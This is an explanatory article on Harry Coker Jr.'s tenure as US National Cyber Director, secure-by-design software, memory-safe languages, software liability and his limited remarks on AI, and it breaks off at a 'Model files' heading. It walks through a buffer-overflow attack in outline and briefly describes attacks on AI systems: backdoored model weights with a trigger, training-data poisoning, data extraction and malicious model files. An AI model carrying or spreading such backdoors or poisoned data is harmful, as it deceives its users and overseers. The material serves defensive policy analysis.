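# Harry Coker Jr. on secure-by-design software and AI security

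## Who is Harry Coker Jr., and what does "secure by design" mean?

Harry Coker Jr., the US National Cyber Director from December 2023 to January 2025, argued at length that software makers should build security into their products before selling them. His readily available speeches contain little about artificial intelligence (AI).

### Coker and his office

Coker graduated from the US Naval Academy, retired from the Navy as a commander in 2000 and then held senior posts at the CIA, some of them in its science and technology branch. From 2017 to 2019 he was executive director, the third-ranking post, at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency. He then worked with several technology firms before President Biden nominated him as cyber director. The Senate confirmed him in December 2023. He later became Maryland's secretary of commerce. ACG's *Hon. Harry Coker*, a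 speaker biography, and The Record's *Coker*, an interview he gave after leaving the cyber director post, cover most of this career.

Coker led the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a small part of the White House. Congress created it at the start of 2021, after a commission on cyber policy found gaps in how federal agencies worked together. Chris Inglis, the first director, started that summer. By January 2025 the office had nearly all of its allotted 85 people, Coker said in a farewell speech published by the White House (2025).

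The office's powers are mostly advisory. Under the U.S. Code's *National Cyber Director* section, the director is the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy and strategy. The director coordinates the agencies as they carry out that strategy, reviews their yearly budget proposals and tells the agency heads whether the proposals fit the strategy. The section does not change the authority of any agency head. The director may issue rules the office needs for its own duties, but those duties do not include supervising private companies.

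ONCD's role in funding gives its advice some weight. Coker said in his farewell speech that the office worked with the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget, to set cyber funding priorities for each agency. But ONCD cannot write binding security rules for pipeline or software companies. The Transportation Security Administration wrote the rules for pipelines after a ransomware attack on the fuel company Colonial Pipeline in May 2021.

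Coker described the office to The Record as a "strategy and policy shop as opposed to an operational shop". He admitted it had struggled to measure its own effect, since the results showed up in other agencies' work. He also thought the division of labour between ONCD, the National Security Council and other cyber offices was still unclear when he left. When Coker told software makers that they should carry more of the burden, he was trying to persuade them, because he could not order a company to change its code. He could get federal agencies to back the idea and prepare legal options for Congress.

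### The strategy he inherited

The White House made this argument in its *National Cybersecurity Strategy* in March 2023, nine months before Coker took office. "I can't take credit for it", he told The Record. At his confirmation hearing, he said the strategy and its implementation plan would be his roadmap, according to The Record's *Hearing on national cyber director nominee sticks to familiar questions*.

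The White House strategy called for two "fundamental shifts". One was to move the burden of defence towards "the most capable and best-positioned actors", which include large technology companies and the federal government. Individuals, small businesses and local governments have little money or time for security, yet one employee's bad click can let an attacker into a system that many people depend on.

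The other shift was meant to reward long-term investment in security. Companies and agencies have to keep today's systems running, which tends to crowd out spending that would pay off only years later. The government was to encourage such spending through its programmes, research money and influence on markets, and to look for places where a light intervention would produce the largest gain.

The line between the burdened and the capable is not always clear. The drafters counted infrastructure operators, such as those running power grids and water plants, among those with limited resources. In the next paragraph, they made the owners and operators of important systems responsible for protecting them, alongside the technology providers who build and service those systems. A small water utility could belong to both groups. Large software makers are clearly among the capable, and "secure by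 design" applies to them.

### Secure by design

Secure by design means building security into a product's design and default settings, instead of leaving users to patch or configure the product later. Designing for security is an old idea, but the US government programme with this name belongs to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps defend American networks. CISA set out the programme on 13 April 2023 in its founding document, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries.

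In it, the agencies distinguished "secure by design" from "secure by default". A product is secure by design if its maker built it to give reasonable protection against intruders, starting from a list of likely threats before anyone writes code. It is secure by default if a customer can use it safely out of the box, without changing settings or paying extra. The agencies compared these default protections to seatbelts, which come with every new car. CISA's later programme page, *Secure by Design*, includes safe defaults in the meaning of secure by design, and that broader sense is the useful one here.

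The agencies wrote that secure-by-design products "will continue to suffer vulnerabilities" and may cost more to build at first. Their case for the approach depends on the claim that a small number of root causes produce a large share of vulnerabilities. If that is right, a software maker who removes one root cause gets rid of many flaws at once, including flaws nobody has found yet.

The guidelines are voluntary, though Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) reported that observers saw them as a first step towards making software companies legally liable for insecure products. CISA also runs a voluntary pledge, in which companies promise a good-faith effort towards seven security goals. Coker said in January 2025 that more than 260 companies had signed it.

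### A worked example: the buffer overflow

The most discussed root cause is poor control of computer memory. Some programming languages let a program read or write parts of memory it should never touch. Memory-safe languages prevent this. NSA's *Software Memory Safety* (2023) cites a Microsoft finding that memory safety problems made up 70 percent of the company's vulnerabilities from 2006 to 2018, and reports a similar share for Google's Chrome browser.

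The classic case is the buffer overflow. A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for data. Suppose a programmer writes a login page in C, an old and very widely used language, and reserves 16 bytes for the user name. An attack could then work like this.

1. The attacker types no ordinary name and sends 40 bytes of data.
2. The program copies the data into the buffer. C does not check whether it fits. That check is the programmer's job, and this programmer forgot it.
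3. The first 16 bytes fill the buffer. The other 24 spill over into the neighbouring memory and overwrite what was there.
4. Among the overwritten data is a return address, the number that tells the processor where to continue once the current routine is done. The attacker has chosen the extra bytes so that this number now points to instructions that suit the attacker.
5. The routine finishes, the processor jumps to the new address, and the attacker's instructions run with whatever privileges the login page had.

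The attacker can find such a flaw without seeing the source code. The NSA describes a technique called fuzzing, in which an attacker feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash. The crash shows that something went wrong in memory, and the attacker then works out what a more carefully built input could do.

If the programmer had written the same page in a memory-safe language such as Rust, Java or Go, the program would keep a record of the buffer's length. When it tried to write the seventeenth byte, an automatic check would find that the position was out of bounds and stop the write. The program would then report an error or shut down. An attacker might still be able to crash the login page repeatedly, but the return address would stay the same and the attacker's instructions would never run. The compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, also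 rejects some memory mistakes before the program can run.

The usual remedy, by contrast, is a patch. Someone has to discover the missing check, perhaps only after an attack. The manufacturer then writes and publishes a correction, but customers remain exposed until they install it, at their own expense. The patch also repairs only one buffer, so if the program has another unchecked buffer, the process has to be repeated. CISA called this a "vicious cycle" in its founding guidance. A memory-safe language shifts the work to the manufacturer, before any customer has the product.

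Operating systems can offer partial protection by shuffling the layout of memory, so that an attacker has trouble guessing addresses, or by refusing to run data as code. The NSA recommends these protections and says they make attacks much harder, though skilled attackers can get around them. In their 2023 guidance, CISA and its partners judged these protections helpful for old code but insufficient to count as secure by design, because the underlying error remains.

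Memory-safe languages have gaps. Most let a programmer switch off the protections for special tasks, and a program written in a safe language may call an older C library, which is still unsafe. The checks can slow a program down. Rewriting a large product is expensive, and programmers have to learn the new language. For these reasons CISA's *Eliminating Buffer Overflow Vulnerabilities* (2025), an alert issued with the FBI, advises manufacturers to write new code in safe languages first and then convert the most exposed old code over time. It cites Google's Android team, which adopted memory-safe languages for new code in 2019 after working out that dealing with memory flaws indefinitely would cost more than preventing them.

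When ONCD published its "Back to the Building Blocks" report, Coker spoke in a White House (2024) statement of a future in which software is "memory safe and secure by design". The NSA (2025) and CISA issued another joint paper on memory-safe languages in June 2025, five months after he left office.

### The parts of an AI system

A buffer overflow is a flaw in ordinary code. An AI system contains plenty of ordinary code but also other parts, and an attacker can target any of them.

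The surrounding software is everything that makes a model usable: the program that loads it, the website that passes users' questions to it, and the databases it draws on. CISA staff members Lai and Spring focused mainly on this software in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* (August 2023). They argued that an attacker who wants to change a model's output may not need to trick the model, because breaking into the computer it runs on also works. The login page in the example above could belong to a chatbot, and the same fix would protect it.

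The core of the system is its model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. RAND, a policy research organisation, calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI developer, because a thief who copies them gets the product of all the data, computing power and research that went into the model. An attacker with write access might instead alter them, for example by adding a backdoor, so that the model works normally until a particular trigger appears and then does what the attacker wants.

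Training data is a third target, and an attacker can reach it long before the model is finished. Data poisoning means corrupting this data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wishes. It is hard to spot in a dataset with millions of entries. Attackers are already poisoning training data, according to NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), guidance that New Zealand's cyber security centre and agencies from seven other countries, including the NSA, released in March 2026. The agencies also warn that someone who questions a model skilfully can sometimes recover pieces of its training data.

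Few developers build an AI system entirely by themselves. They download datasets and trained models, use other people's code libraries, and rent computers and services. These outside components make up the system's supply chain, and each one can bring in security problems from its source. For example, a downloaded model file may contain hidden code that runs as soon as someone opens it. NCSC-NZ and its partners cite 2025 research that found such files still getting past the security checks of popular model-sharing sites.

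## Why did Coker want software makers to bear more responsibility?

Coker's reasons were mostly economic. He argued that companies often gain too little from making technology safe, while other people pay for much of the damage when it fails. He developed the argument in three speeches between August 2024 and January 2025.

### What the market rewards

In a speech at Columbia University on 13 November 2024, Coker said that buyers sometimes reward the company that gets to market first, even if its product is not secure (White House, 2024). A firm that pays for better security can lose customers to a rival that skipped the expense and charges less. Coker did not attribute this to malice, saying he had "never met anyone who is looking to get hacked."

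If hackers shut down a power company, the company loses some revenue, but the town without electricity loses much more. Coker said that such companies bring society far greater benefits than their shareholders can capture, so protecting against every consequence of an attack will never be purely in their business interest. He thought it was the government's job to make up the difference.

In that passage he was talking about the operators of power, water and payment systems. His office, ONCD, had already made a similar argument about software makers in its February 2024 technical report, *Back to the Building Blocks*. ONCD wrote that manufacturers have too little incentive to spend on secure development, and that customers do not demand better software "because they do not know how to measure it".

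### An invented example

A made-up example shows how the incentive fails. Suppose a software product has a 20 percent chance of a serious breach each year, and a breach costs the maker $1 million and its customers $9 million. A safer design would cut the chance of a breach to 10 percent but cost the maker $500,000 a year.

| Whose losses count | Loss per breach | Expected yearly loss now | With the safer design | Yearly saving |
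|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's own | $1m | $0.2m | $0.1m | $0.1m |
| The maker's, if it must pay half of customers' losses | $5.5m | $1.1m | $0.55m | $0.55m |
| Everyone's together | $10m | $2m | $1m | $1m |

The safer design would save $1 million a year in total and cost half that, so it is worth building. But the maker would spend $0.5 million to save itself $0.1 million, so it declines. If the maker had to cover half of its customers' losses, it would save $0.55 million and invest. In this example, the maker would invest once it had to cover more than four ninths of those losses, or about 44 percent.

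The safer design would save customers $0.9 million a year for an extra $0.5 million, but they can't tell a safer product from one whose maker merely claims to have done the work, so they buy the cheaper one. Some victims, such as the patients of a hospital that bought the software, were never customers.

If the safer design cost $1.2 million a year, though, it would waste money, and a rule requiring it would do harm. Coker recognised this problem. He warned at Columbia that if the government could not target the gap between private and public risk, it might subsidise investments that companies would have made anyway, or burden those companies with paperwork. ONCD was still looking for ways to measure the gap, and he asked the audience for ideas.

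### Building codes

On 7 January 2025 Coker gave his farewell speech at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. In the White House text, he compared digital technology to fire, which made civilisation possible but causes terrible harm when it is out of control. He argued that a city needs good firefighters, but also building codes, so that fewer fires start and buildings survive the ones that do. He said cybersecurity policy had always been reactive, and he wanted it to start with the foundations.

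Responsibility should fall on the maker because most software customers cannot inspect how their software is built, just as a tenant cannot inspect the wiring behind the walls.

The comparison with building codes is less convincing on enforcement. A building inspector can check wiring against a standard, but ONCD called measuring software one of the hardest open research problems. For example, the number of known flaws in a program is a poor guide to the flaws nobody has found. Unlike fire, attackers also look for whatever the programmers missed.

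### What Coker asked of researchers and volunteers

In an August 2024 speech at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, Coker described problems that had lasted for decades even though engineers knew about them (White House, 2024). He said that developers still wrote critical software in C because it was convenient, and that attackers could still divert much American internet traffic. "Policy is needed to address these problems", he said, but added that policy takes time and that the president could not solve them with an order.

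He also told the security researchers in the room that they were among the capable actors who should carry more responsibility, referring to their practice of finding flaws and reporting them responsibly. He said ONCD hoped for their help with its liability work.

This request shows that the argument contains two different reasons for giving someone a burden: their ability and the risk their decisions create. Outside researchers who find flaws in a software maker's product have the ability, but the maker's decisions created the risk. The economic argument supports making companies pay for harm they could have prevented. It gives no reason to make researchers pay, and Coker did not suggest that.

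Open-source software, which anyone may copy and change, is a harder case. Its developers create the risk, but many have no money to reduce it. Coker said "tiny bands of volunteers" maintained vital packages on almost no budget. Making them liable could drive them away. At DEF CON, he pointed to public support instead. The Department of Homeland Security was investing more than $11 million in open-source security, and a new project would find out how much infrastructure operators relied on such software.

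### Memory safety and the cost of old code

*Back to the Building Blocks*, the most technical part of ONCD's campaign, mainly recommended that manufacturers adopt memory-safe languages, which prevent flaws such as the buffer overflow in the login page. In a statement reported by MeriTalk, Coker said the nation has "the ability – and the responsibility" to prevent whole classes of bugs.

ONCD traced memory flaws from the Morris worm of 1988, an early self-spreading program, to an attack on iPhones in 2023. Its figure for how common these flaws are adds no new evidence, because it comes from Microsoft, as does the figure the NSA cites. ONCD wrote that memory flaws nearly disappear when developers move large programs to a memory-safe language, and its evidence for this came from Google's Android system.

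ONCD accepted that memory-safe languages do not suit every program. Spacecraft software needs precise timing and close control of the hardware, and Rust, the most promising memory-safe language for the job, had not yet been proven in space. For such cases, it suggested chips that check memory access, along with formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program meets a stated requirement.

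Many serious flaws have nothing to do with memory. ONCD's example of a hard-to-measure risk was Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a logging library that organisations all over the world used. The library was written in Java, which is already memory-safe. Cybersecurity Dive, reporting on the Columbia speech, noted that many recent attacks on critical systems had exploited badly configured computers and flaws in security tools. Switching to a memory-safe language would not fix bad configurations, though better default settings would help.

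The usual objection to memory-safe languages is the cost of rewriting old code. In a May 2024 talk, Coker said developers had "been slow to adopt them" (Edwards, 2024, *Harry Coker on ONCD's Efforts to Implement National Cybersecurity Strategy*). Like CISA, ONCD advised companies to start with the riskiest old code. In January 2025, Coker said DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was putting about $250 million into technical solutions in line with the report.

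AI coding agents can now do much of the rewriting, so the cost objection is weaker than it was when Coker spoke. A power plant's control software would still be hard to replace, because engineers would have to show that the new program behaves like the old one on equipment they can rarely switch off.

### The pledge and the government's purchasing power

Coker described CISA's voluntary pledge, which has more than 260 signatories, as a commitment to parts of a "model building code". The pledge is weak by his own standard, because he said in the same speech that building codes are only valuable when people adhere to them, and that a voluntary-only approach had clearly not been enough for pipelines. The number of signatories measures only how many have promised to adhere. In the invented example, signing would change the maker's decision only if customers trusted the pledge enough to pay more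 for the product.

Federal purchasing has more force because a maker that ignores the government's terms can lose a very large customer. At Columbia, Coker cited Executive Order 14028, which President Biden issued after Russian hackers reached federal systems through the company SolarWinds. Under the policy that followed, agencies had to collect a form from each software supplier attesting that the supplier used secure development practices.

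The Trump administration reversed most of this. In June 2025, the president deleted several parts of Biden's last cybersecurity order with a new order, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025). The administration had also dropped a plan to write the form into federal purchasing rules, according to *Software De-Simplified*, a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). On 23 January 2026, the White House budget director ended the requirement to collect the form. Vought (2026) wrote in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* that the old rules were "unproven and burdensome" and put compliance ahead of real investment in security.

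Agencies may still use the form and ask suppliers for a list of the components in their software, but each agency now has to decide for itself how to check its suppliers. That moves some of the work from software makers back to buyers. Coker wanted the opposite, although he also counted the federal government among those capable of bearing more responsibility.

The June 2025 order kept part of the purchasing approach. It continued work on federal guidance for secure software development and told officials to prepare purchasing rules that would require suppliers of consumer smart devices to put a government security label on them by January 2027. If buyers learn to trust the label, it could help them recognise good security, which ONCD complained they cannot do.

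### Regulation, and the time it takes

Coker told the Columbia audience that regulation "can and does incentivize investment" and pointed out that people hold up heavily regulated industries such as finance as models of good security. He also said that not every problem calls for a rule.

The objection Coker took most seriously was the burden of compliance. Chief information security officers, who run companies' cyber defences, had reported spending 30 to 50 percent of their time on it, often to satisfy duplicate requirements, which left less time for stopping attackers. The evidence for this figure is thin. At Columbia, Coker said it came from a survey in one sector, but in his farewell speech he attributed it to one respondent to a government request for information.

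Coker wanted regulators to harmonise their rules by agreeing on common requirements and accepting one another's findings. A pipeline company would still face special rules for the machinery that controls its flow, but it would not have to prove the same thing about its office computers to several agencies. Senators Gary Peters and James Lankford sponsored a bill to put the national cyber director in charge of this work. It passed a Senate committee but went no further before the session ended, according to Federal News Network's *WH national cyber director finalizing software liability proposals*.

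The idea of simplifying cyber rules outlasted Coker's term. His successor, Sean Cairncross, promised to streamline them and to check that incident reporting was not too burdensome, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Leader Explores Changes in Incident Reporting Rules* (2026). ONCD still had limited authority over other agencies, and Frazier's *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (2026) urged Congress to let the office make sure that their rules did not conflict. But the two directors' goals differ. Coker wanted to remove duplicate rules while keeping minimum requirements for critical infrastructure. The administration's new strategy, *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (White House, 2026), warns against reducing defence to a "costly checklist". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"*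 (2026) counts this part of the strategy among the clearest departures from the 2023 strategy.

### Software liability in the United States

Liability would change software makers' financial incentives most directly, as the second row of the table shows. The 2023 strategy called for holding companies liable for poor security practices, with a safe harbour (legal protection) for those that follow recognised standards. ONCD was already working on this before Coker arrived. Nick Leiserson, an ONCD official, suggested that practices drawn up by industry and the US standards agency NIST could define the safe harbour, according to *National Cyber Director office opens discussion on liability, role of safe harbor* (Friedman, 2023).

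With a safe harbour, a careful maker knows in advance what it must do to avoid a lawsuit. But makers may do only what the standard lists. Wong, quoted in R Street Institute's *Stakeholders identify challenges facing Cairncross as top White House cyber official*, worried that the Biden-era framework risked becoming too rigid to keep up with how fast software changes.

Coker said at DEF CON, "We are developing a software liability proposal" (Mitchell, 2024, *National Cyber Director Coker teases upcoming software liability proposal*). His office brought legal researchers to the White House to discuss it. In his farewell speech, he said that a range of detailed options was ready for the next administration and Congress, but he told reporters afterwards that ONCD was still finalising them. He expected "a set of options on various extremes".

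He also said that some companies wanted software makers to be held liable. These companies use other firms' software and are blamed when it fails. Defense One's *US has 'a lot of work to do' on network defenses* linked their interest to attacks in which hackers break into one organisation through another's product.

Coker left office with none of the options adopted. The March 2026 strategy promises to "address liability" in the same sentence as reducing compliance burdens. That phrase could mean making software companies pay for harm or protecting companies from lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) notes that the strategy came out without the action plan that might have settled the question. The report also notes that in the earlier strategy the government asked companies to help build more secure products, while in the new one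 it encourages them to find and disrupt hostile networks.

### The European test

The European Union has gone further. Its revised product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), treat software as a product, including cloud services and AI systems. Liability is "no-fault", so a victim does not have to show that the maker was careless. A security vulnerability can count as a defect, for example if the product fails to meet safety-related cybersecurity requirements.

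The rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can order a company to hand over evidence and lower the standard of proof in very complex cases, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Germany passed its version in October, and its courts will have to decide when a software fault justifies compensation, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*.

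The directive exempts volunteers who develop or share free, open-source software outside any business. But a company that builds their code into a commercial product can be liable if the code is defective. This matches Coker's view that the burden should fall on those best able to carry it.

The directive is a narrow test of his wider argument, though. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or the loss of data that they do not use for work. A family might have a case if an attacker destroyed its photos and it had no backup. Leaks of personal data and purely financial losses do not count, though privacy law may offer another route for leaks. A factory that stands idle for a week after a ransomware attack therefore cannot claim for the lost production.

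Suppose the maker in the invented example sold its product in Europe, and $2 million of its customers' $9 million loss fell on individuals in forms that the directive covers. The maker would then face a loss of $3 million per breach. The safer design would save it $0.3 million a year, so it would still decline to spend the $0.5 million that the design costs. For products that mostly harm businesses, a disappointing result in Europe would be weak evidence about the broader liability that ONCD was considering. A maker of smart locks or medical devices is more exposed under the directive, because its failures can injure people or damage their homes.

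The effect will also be hard to isolate. Since 11 September 2026, another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has required makers of digital products to warn of a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it, and to send a full notification within 72 hours (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). Companies may improve their products because of either law, and more reporting could make software look less safe at first even if it is getting safer.

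## What did Coker say about AI?

Coker mentioned AI at least five times between his confirmation hearing in November 2023 and the end of his term in January 2025, usually in a sentence or less. He described it as a tool for defenders and as a source of problems that he did not specify. He did not discuss how to secure an AI system in any of these remarks, or argue that AI developers in particular should carry more of the burden.

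### The confirmation hearing

Coker gave his longest answer on AI on 2 November 2023, before he took office. President Biden had released an executive order on AI three days earlier. Senator Richard Blumenthal noted that it covered malicious deepfakes, the cybersecurity of infrastructure and protections for AI models. He complained that AI had "barely received any mention" in the National Cybersecurity Strategy, and asked what Coker would focus on. The exchange is near the end of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's official transcript, *Nominations of Harry Coker, Jr., Jeff Rezmovic, and Suzanne E. Summerlin* (2024).

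Coker replied that AI, like many emerging technologies, had pros and cons, and he started with the pros. He said defenders need AI to work through the "mounds of data" they require and produce something they can act on in time. This was an area, he said, where AI "can and must support cybersecurity". As an invented example, suppose a hospital's computers record two million logins, file openings and network connections a day, and its only security analyst can look into 50 of them, so software has to choose which 50.

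He was much vaguer about the cons, saying there were "other sides that we need to be concerned about" without naming any. He admitted he had not finished reading the order, which ran to more than 100 pages. From what he had seen, it recognised the concerns, and he thought they should get attention along with the benefits.

Blumenthal gave Coker a chance to talk about protecting AI models, but Coker didn't take it. Protecting models is closely related to using AI to detect attacks, because the program that picks out the hospital's 50 suspicious events is itself a target. An attacker who can make it miss one login no longer has to hide from the analyst.

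Blumenthal then asked what assignments Coker would have under the order. Coker mentioned only ONCD's seat on the White House AI Council.

Earlier in the same hearing, Senator Jacky Rosen, a former programmer, asked whether Coker would make sure that federal agencies bought secure-by-design products. He answered that companies should not think only about being first to market, that their products needed to be "secure to market", and that the government could create incentives for this. According to Nextgov's *Cyber Director nominee talks AI, collaboration at confirmation hearing* (2023), he also praised CISA's secure-by-design guidance. Nobody asked him whether the same principle applied to AI, and he did not raise it himself.

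The senators also sent Coker written questions before and after the hearing. His answers, which may include more about AI, fill about 30 pages of the printed record but aren't in the online text.

### The record by date

| Date | Event | What Coker said about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2023 | Senate confirmation hearing | AI must help to analyse security data, but also raises concerns |
| 22 May 2024 | McCrary Institute | ONCD's report on US cybersecurity examines "the power of artificial intelligence" |
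| 23 May 2024 | President's telecommunications advisory committee | Nothing |
| July 2024 | Press interview | AI will make science and engineering degrees even less necessary for cyber jobs |
| 10 August 2024 | DEF CON | Nothing in the prepared text |
| 13 August 2024 | White House event on post-quantum cryptography | Nothing in the prepared text |
| 15 October 2024 | Singapore International Cyber Week | Nothing in the prepared text |
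| 13 November 2024 | Columbia University | Nothing in the prepared text |
| 14 November 2024 | President's telecommunications advisory committee | Nothing in the minutes |
| 7 January 2025 | Farewell speech | AI and quantum computing are among the hardest problems |
| 18 January 2025 | White House essay | AI is one of the technologies changing America's strategic position |

In *National Cyber Director Coker Remarks at the McCrary Institute at Auburn University* (2024), given at the university's centre for cyber and infrastructure security, Coker listed five trends that his office had examined in a report to the president and Congress. The first four were plainly threats: risks to infrastructure, ransomware, supply chain attacks and commercial spyware. AI came last, and Coker's word "power" could refer to a threat, a benefit or both. He then went straight on to the government's plans. McAdory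 (2024) covered the event for Auburn in *National cyber director discusses National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan*, which included Coker's comments on Chinese hackers but did not mention AI.

The next day he spoke to the president's telecommunications advisory committee (NSTAC), whose members are mostly senior executives of telecoms and technology companies. His prepared text, *National Cyber Director Coker Remarks for the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory* (2024), covers three "hard problems": protecting space systems, securing the routes that internet traffic takes, and filling some 500,000 vacant cyber jobs. The minutes in NSTAC's *Member Meeting Open Session* (2024) follow the prepared text closely and contain nothing on AI.

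In July he told a reporter that people did not need a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to contribute to cybersecurity. CyberScoop's *Coker's top priorities* reports his only known forecast about AI, which is that such degrees would matter even less as AI became more important in the field.

In Singapore, Coker named three technical challenges that needed a global response: internet routing, memory-safe software and preparing for quantum computers. AI was not among them in the prepared text published by the White House (2024).

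### The missing speeches

The White House's archived lists of Coker's remarks include no text for several other events where he spoke in 2024: the RSA security conference in May, a Consumer Technology Association conversation at the end of July, the BDPA conference on 3 August, Black Hat the following week and CyberTalks on 30 October. The lists are incomplete, since the summer list also omits his DEF CON remarks, which the White House did publish.

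The most important gap in the record is Coker's keynote at the awards gala of BDPA, an association of technology professionals founded in 1975 as Black Data Processing Associates. The conference's theme was "Forged by the Power of AI", so he may well have discussed AI, but bdpatoday's *National Cyber Czar Addresses Industry Executives and Community Leaders During BDPACON24* (2024) gives his biography without quoting him.

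The record of the other events has fewer gaps. At RSA, Coker presented the same report on US cybersecurity that he described at the McCrary Institute, and told the audience there was reason for optimism. *A Conversation with the White House National Cyber Director* (2024), a summary by the trade association CTA, describes a discussion of progress on the national strategy.

On 7 February 2024, Coker gave his first major Washington speech as director, to the Information Technology Industry Council. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he warned that hackers linked to China were trying to get into American infrastructure so they could disrupt it early in a war. It is unclear from that coverage whether he also mentioned AI. The table leaves out eight talks at colleges and education events that are also on the White House lists.

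Prepared texts also omit the conversation afterwards. At DEF CON, Coker's opening remarks led into an interview with Jay Healey, and the whole session was scheduled to last 45 minutes, according to InfoconDB's *Fireside Chat with Jay Healey and National Cyber Director Harry Coker, Jr* (2024). Coker announced four topics: memory safety, internet routing, firmware (the software built into hardware) and open-source software. The programme added space systems, but AI could still have come up.

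Given these gaps, Coker may have discussed the security of AI elsewhere, but he did not make it a theme of his major speeches. He left it out when he chose hard problems to present to technology executives in May and shared technical challenges to present to an international audience in October.

### His last two weeks in office

Coker came closest to treating AI as a security problem in his farewell speech on 7 January 2025. Near the end, he said the country needed partnerships to tackle its most difficult problems, among them "the challenges posed by A.I. and quantum computing". He did not say what the challenges of AI were, and his next sentence was about state and local governments.

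Coker gave quantum computing more attention than AI in the same speech. He had already said that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could disrupt the way people send sensitive information over the internet, and that the government was developing new encryption to resist it, but he gave no similar explanation for AI.

FDD's full transcript, *Cyber Strategies and Successes* (2025), includes the conversation after the speech, in which neither Coker nor the moderator, Mark Montgomery, mentioned AI. Montgomery asked about China, budgets, the workforce, local government and the division of work within the White House.

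Eleven days later, in an essay for the White House website, Coker (2025) wrote that innovations in cyber, AI and uncrewed military platforms had changed America's strategic position, with quantum computing still to come. He called these developments both opportunities and threats. AI is part of the background in the essay, which is mostly about Chinese hackers and the shortage of money for defence. It ends by asking for cybersecurity to be given a higher priority and funded accordingly.

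### What his office and other officials said

At the McCrary Institute, Coker described a report that ONCD published on 7 May 2024. The office chose AI as one of the report's five trends, which shows that his staff considered the subject important. Anything more specific in the report is the office's view, which Coker does not repeat in his own speeches.

CISA made the direct connection between AI and secure by design in Lai and Spring's article, published four months before Coker took office. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, spoke about AI at DEF CON on 9 August 2024, the day before Coker's appearance. She wanted the government to use AI for defence while "addressing the risks from these technologies to critical infrastructure". Mitchell (2024), in *Top U.S. cyber officials embrace AI for hunting system vulnerabilities*, reported that Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for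 cyber and emerging technology, also endorsed AI at the conference as a way to find flaws.

NSTAC's minutes, *Member Meeting* (2025), record a similar contrast at the telecommunications committee's next in-person meeting with all three offices, on 14 November. Coker talked about hostile states, criminal groups and cooperation with industry. CISA's deputy director, Nitin Natarajan, listed four priorities for 2025, with secure by design and the risks and opportunities of AI as separate items. Neuberger then presented the first national security memorandum on AI.

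### Why did he say so little?

Coker never gave a reason, but he may have thought AI needed no separate principles. In his conversation with Montgomery, he called the national strategy "threat- and technology-agnostic", which could mean its principles already cover AI. His argument about incentives would apply equally to makers of insecure chatbots and makers of insecure payroll software.

The context gives this reading little support, though. Montgomery had asked about threats from China and from criminals, and Coker replied with his comparison to building codes. Montgomery then explained the "threat" half of the phrase by saying that an organisation that gets better at keeping out Chinese hackers will also be better at keeping out ransomware gangs. Neither of them explained the "technology" half or applied it to AI.

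Coker was also willing to single out a technology. He devoted his whole speech of 13 August 2024 to the danger that quantum computers pose to encryption. In the text published by the White House, he explained that spies were already collecting encrypted data to read once they had the machines to do so. He warned of exposed secrets, forged digital signatures that would let hackers send fake government messages, and interruptions to power and healthcare, and then described what agencies had to do. He could have given a similar speech about poisoned training data or stolen model weights without departing from a technology-agnostic strategy.

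He more likely left AI to others. Neuberger had "emerging technology" in her job title and presented the AI memorandum, CISA had its own AI work, and the only role Coker named for ONCD was a seat on a council. Deferring to them would also have fit how he saw his job. He told CyberScoop "we don't have to be first in line", as long as the agencies were pushing in the same direction. He said he spoke with Neuberger and met with Easterly every week.

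This explanation has a weakness too, because Coker often spoke about work that other agencies led. The standards agency NIST had spent eight years developing the new encryption that he praised in August, and CISA ran the secure-by-design pledge. But ONCD had its own encryption work. With the budget office, the National Security Council and the NSA, it was getting agencies to list where they used vulnerable methods.

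Coker's farewell speech suggests how ONCD picked its subjects. He said the office had taken on problems that people had discussed for years or decades, and that each "needed a dedicated leader". Internet routing fits that description. Engineers sketched the current system in 1989, and a partial remedy had existed since 2012, but the government had still not registered most of its own internet addresses for it when Coker took office. Memory flaws, software liability and duplicate regulation were also old problems with no clear owner. AI security was newer as a political subject, and at least two other offices were already working on it or competing for a share of it.

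Even so, those offices may not have had formal responsibility for AI. Coker thought the division of labour was still unclear when he left, and he told The Record that this had made the offices less efficient. Asked what he would have done with another six months or a year, he said his first priority would have been clarifying those roles. He also wanted fewer political appointees at ONCD and more help for state and local governments, but he did not mention AI in his answer.

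## Do secure-by-design principles work for AI models, data and supply chains?

What follows tests Coker's general argument and does not report his views.

A software maker who adopts a memory-safe language removes a whole class of flaws for every customer, and that is the standard for judging secure-by-design principles in AI. AI developers can meet it for model files and for some kinds of data tampering. Nobody has found a way to meet it for the models themselves, although developers can limit the damage from inputs that trick a model.

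### Model files

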